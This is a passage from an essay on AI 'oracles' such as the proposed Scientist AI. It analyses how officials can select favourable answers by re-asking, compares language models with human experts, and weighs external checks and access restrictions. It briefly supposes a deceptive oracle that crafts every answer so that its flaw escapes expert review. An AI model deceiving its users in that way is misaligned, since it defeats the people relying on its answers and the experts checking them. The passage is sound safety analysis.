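| Ask twice, and a third time if the answers differ; go by the majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Ask up to three times, stopping at the first "safe" | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The second and third rules use at most three queries each, and a record of a single run can look the same under both. A user who gets "unsafe" and then "safe" could have just started an honest check or just finished searching for a "safe" answer. Only the user making an honest check would also have asked again if the first answer had been "safe".

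A fair rule isn't enough, because asking again can't expose an error the oracle makes every time. Evidence from outside the oracle is better, and the Scientist AI could make it easier to find. Along with a probability, it can return the intermediate statements its reasoning relied on. If one of them is that ambulances reach the next hospital in 20 minutes, the council can check it by timing the drive.

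Asking again also conflicts with the counterfactual design, which forbids this after an answer has been erased. If the answer has been read, a new answer no longer means the same thing. A council therefore can't combine all the proposed safeguards and assume their protections add up. Checking is most useful when the council does it, since the official who chose the answer has the least reason to look for a mistake in it.

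### What defenders can say

Defenders of oracles can fairly point out that a user has much less room to select a favorable answer when the oracle reports a probability than when it gives a one-word verdict. Suppose the correct probability that closure is safe is 10%, and that wording shifts the reported figure at random. Potash measured such shifts for a related quantity and found standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.64 in log-odds, depending on the model. If the shifts here are of similar size, normally distributed and independent, the highest of ten reported probabilities averages about 12% for the steadiest model and 23% for the least steady. Even with a hundred wordings, the highest figure from the least steady model would average only about 36%. If the oracle instead answers "safe" or "unsafe", an official who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unqualified "safe".

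Selecting among answers can still work in borderline cases. If the correct probability is 80% and the council requires 90%, an official who tries up to ten wordings has a 66% chance of reaching the threshold with the least consistent model and a chance close to zero with the most consistent one. The probability format therefore helps most when the model is consistent and the council insists on a particular question.

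An oracle's honesty still protects a user who selects among its answers. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) argues that the predictor it proposes may withhold knowledge but won't lie. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.) An official who searches through honest answers may keep a mistaken one, but the mistake will be an ordinary one that an expert has some chance of spotting. A deceptive oracle, like the designer of a siren world, could write every answer so that the official keeps it and the expert misses the flaw.

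Defenders can also reply that people have always selected among human experts. An official who wants to close a hospital can consult several health economists and quote the one who agrees. Human experts may offer more variety per consultation than language models do. If the experts' judgements correlate at 0.2, which is within the range typical of human forecasters, the most favourable of ten is on average 1.38 standard deviations above the mean. At the correlation of 0.77 found between language models, the most favourable of ten answers is on average only 0.74 standard deviations above the mean, and it would take about 300 answers to match the ten experts.

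However, three hundred answers may take an afternoon, while ten expert reports can take months and need an approved budget. Experts also remember what they advised. An economist who warned against closure may read about the decision in the newspaper and object in public, and the council can call others in the same small field to ask whether the official approached them. The comparison shows that selection is an old problem that institutions can manage, but they have managed it partly because consulting experts was slow, expensive and hard to keep secret. An oracle removes those obstacles.

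Critics on AI safety forums object that an oracle with no aims of its own is still dangerous by default, because it amplifies its users' incentives and rivalries. When one critic raised this objection to an oracle proposal, its author agreed and said the proposal did not address how to coordinate the people who hold such systems.

Bengio similarly told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to concentrate power is probably more likely than a loss of control over the AI, since he now sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control. He wants a diverse group of countries to decide together how people use advanced AI.

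The critics' point doesn't make a disinterested oracle worse than a scheming one, which would add its own aims to those of its users. It does affect who should have access. Restricting an oracle to approved users, as LawZero's researchers propose, would keep out some people who mean harm. But if the official is approved and the hospital's defenders are not, the defenders can't put the question to the oracle themselves.
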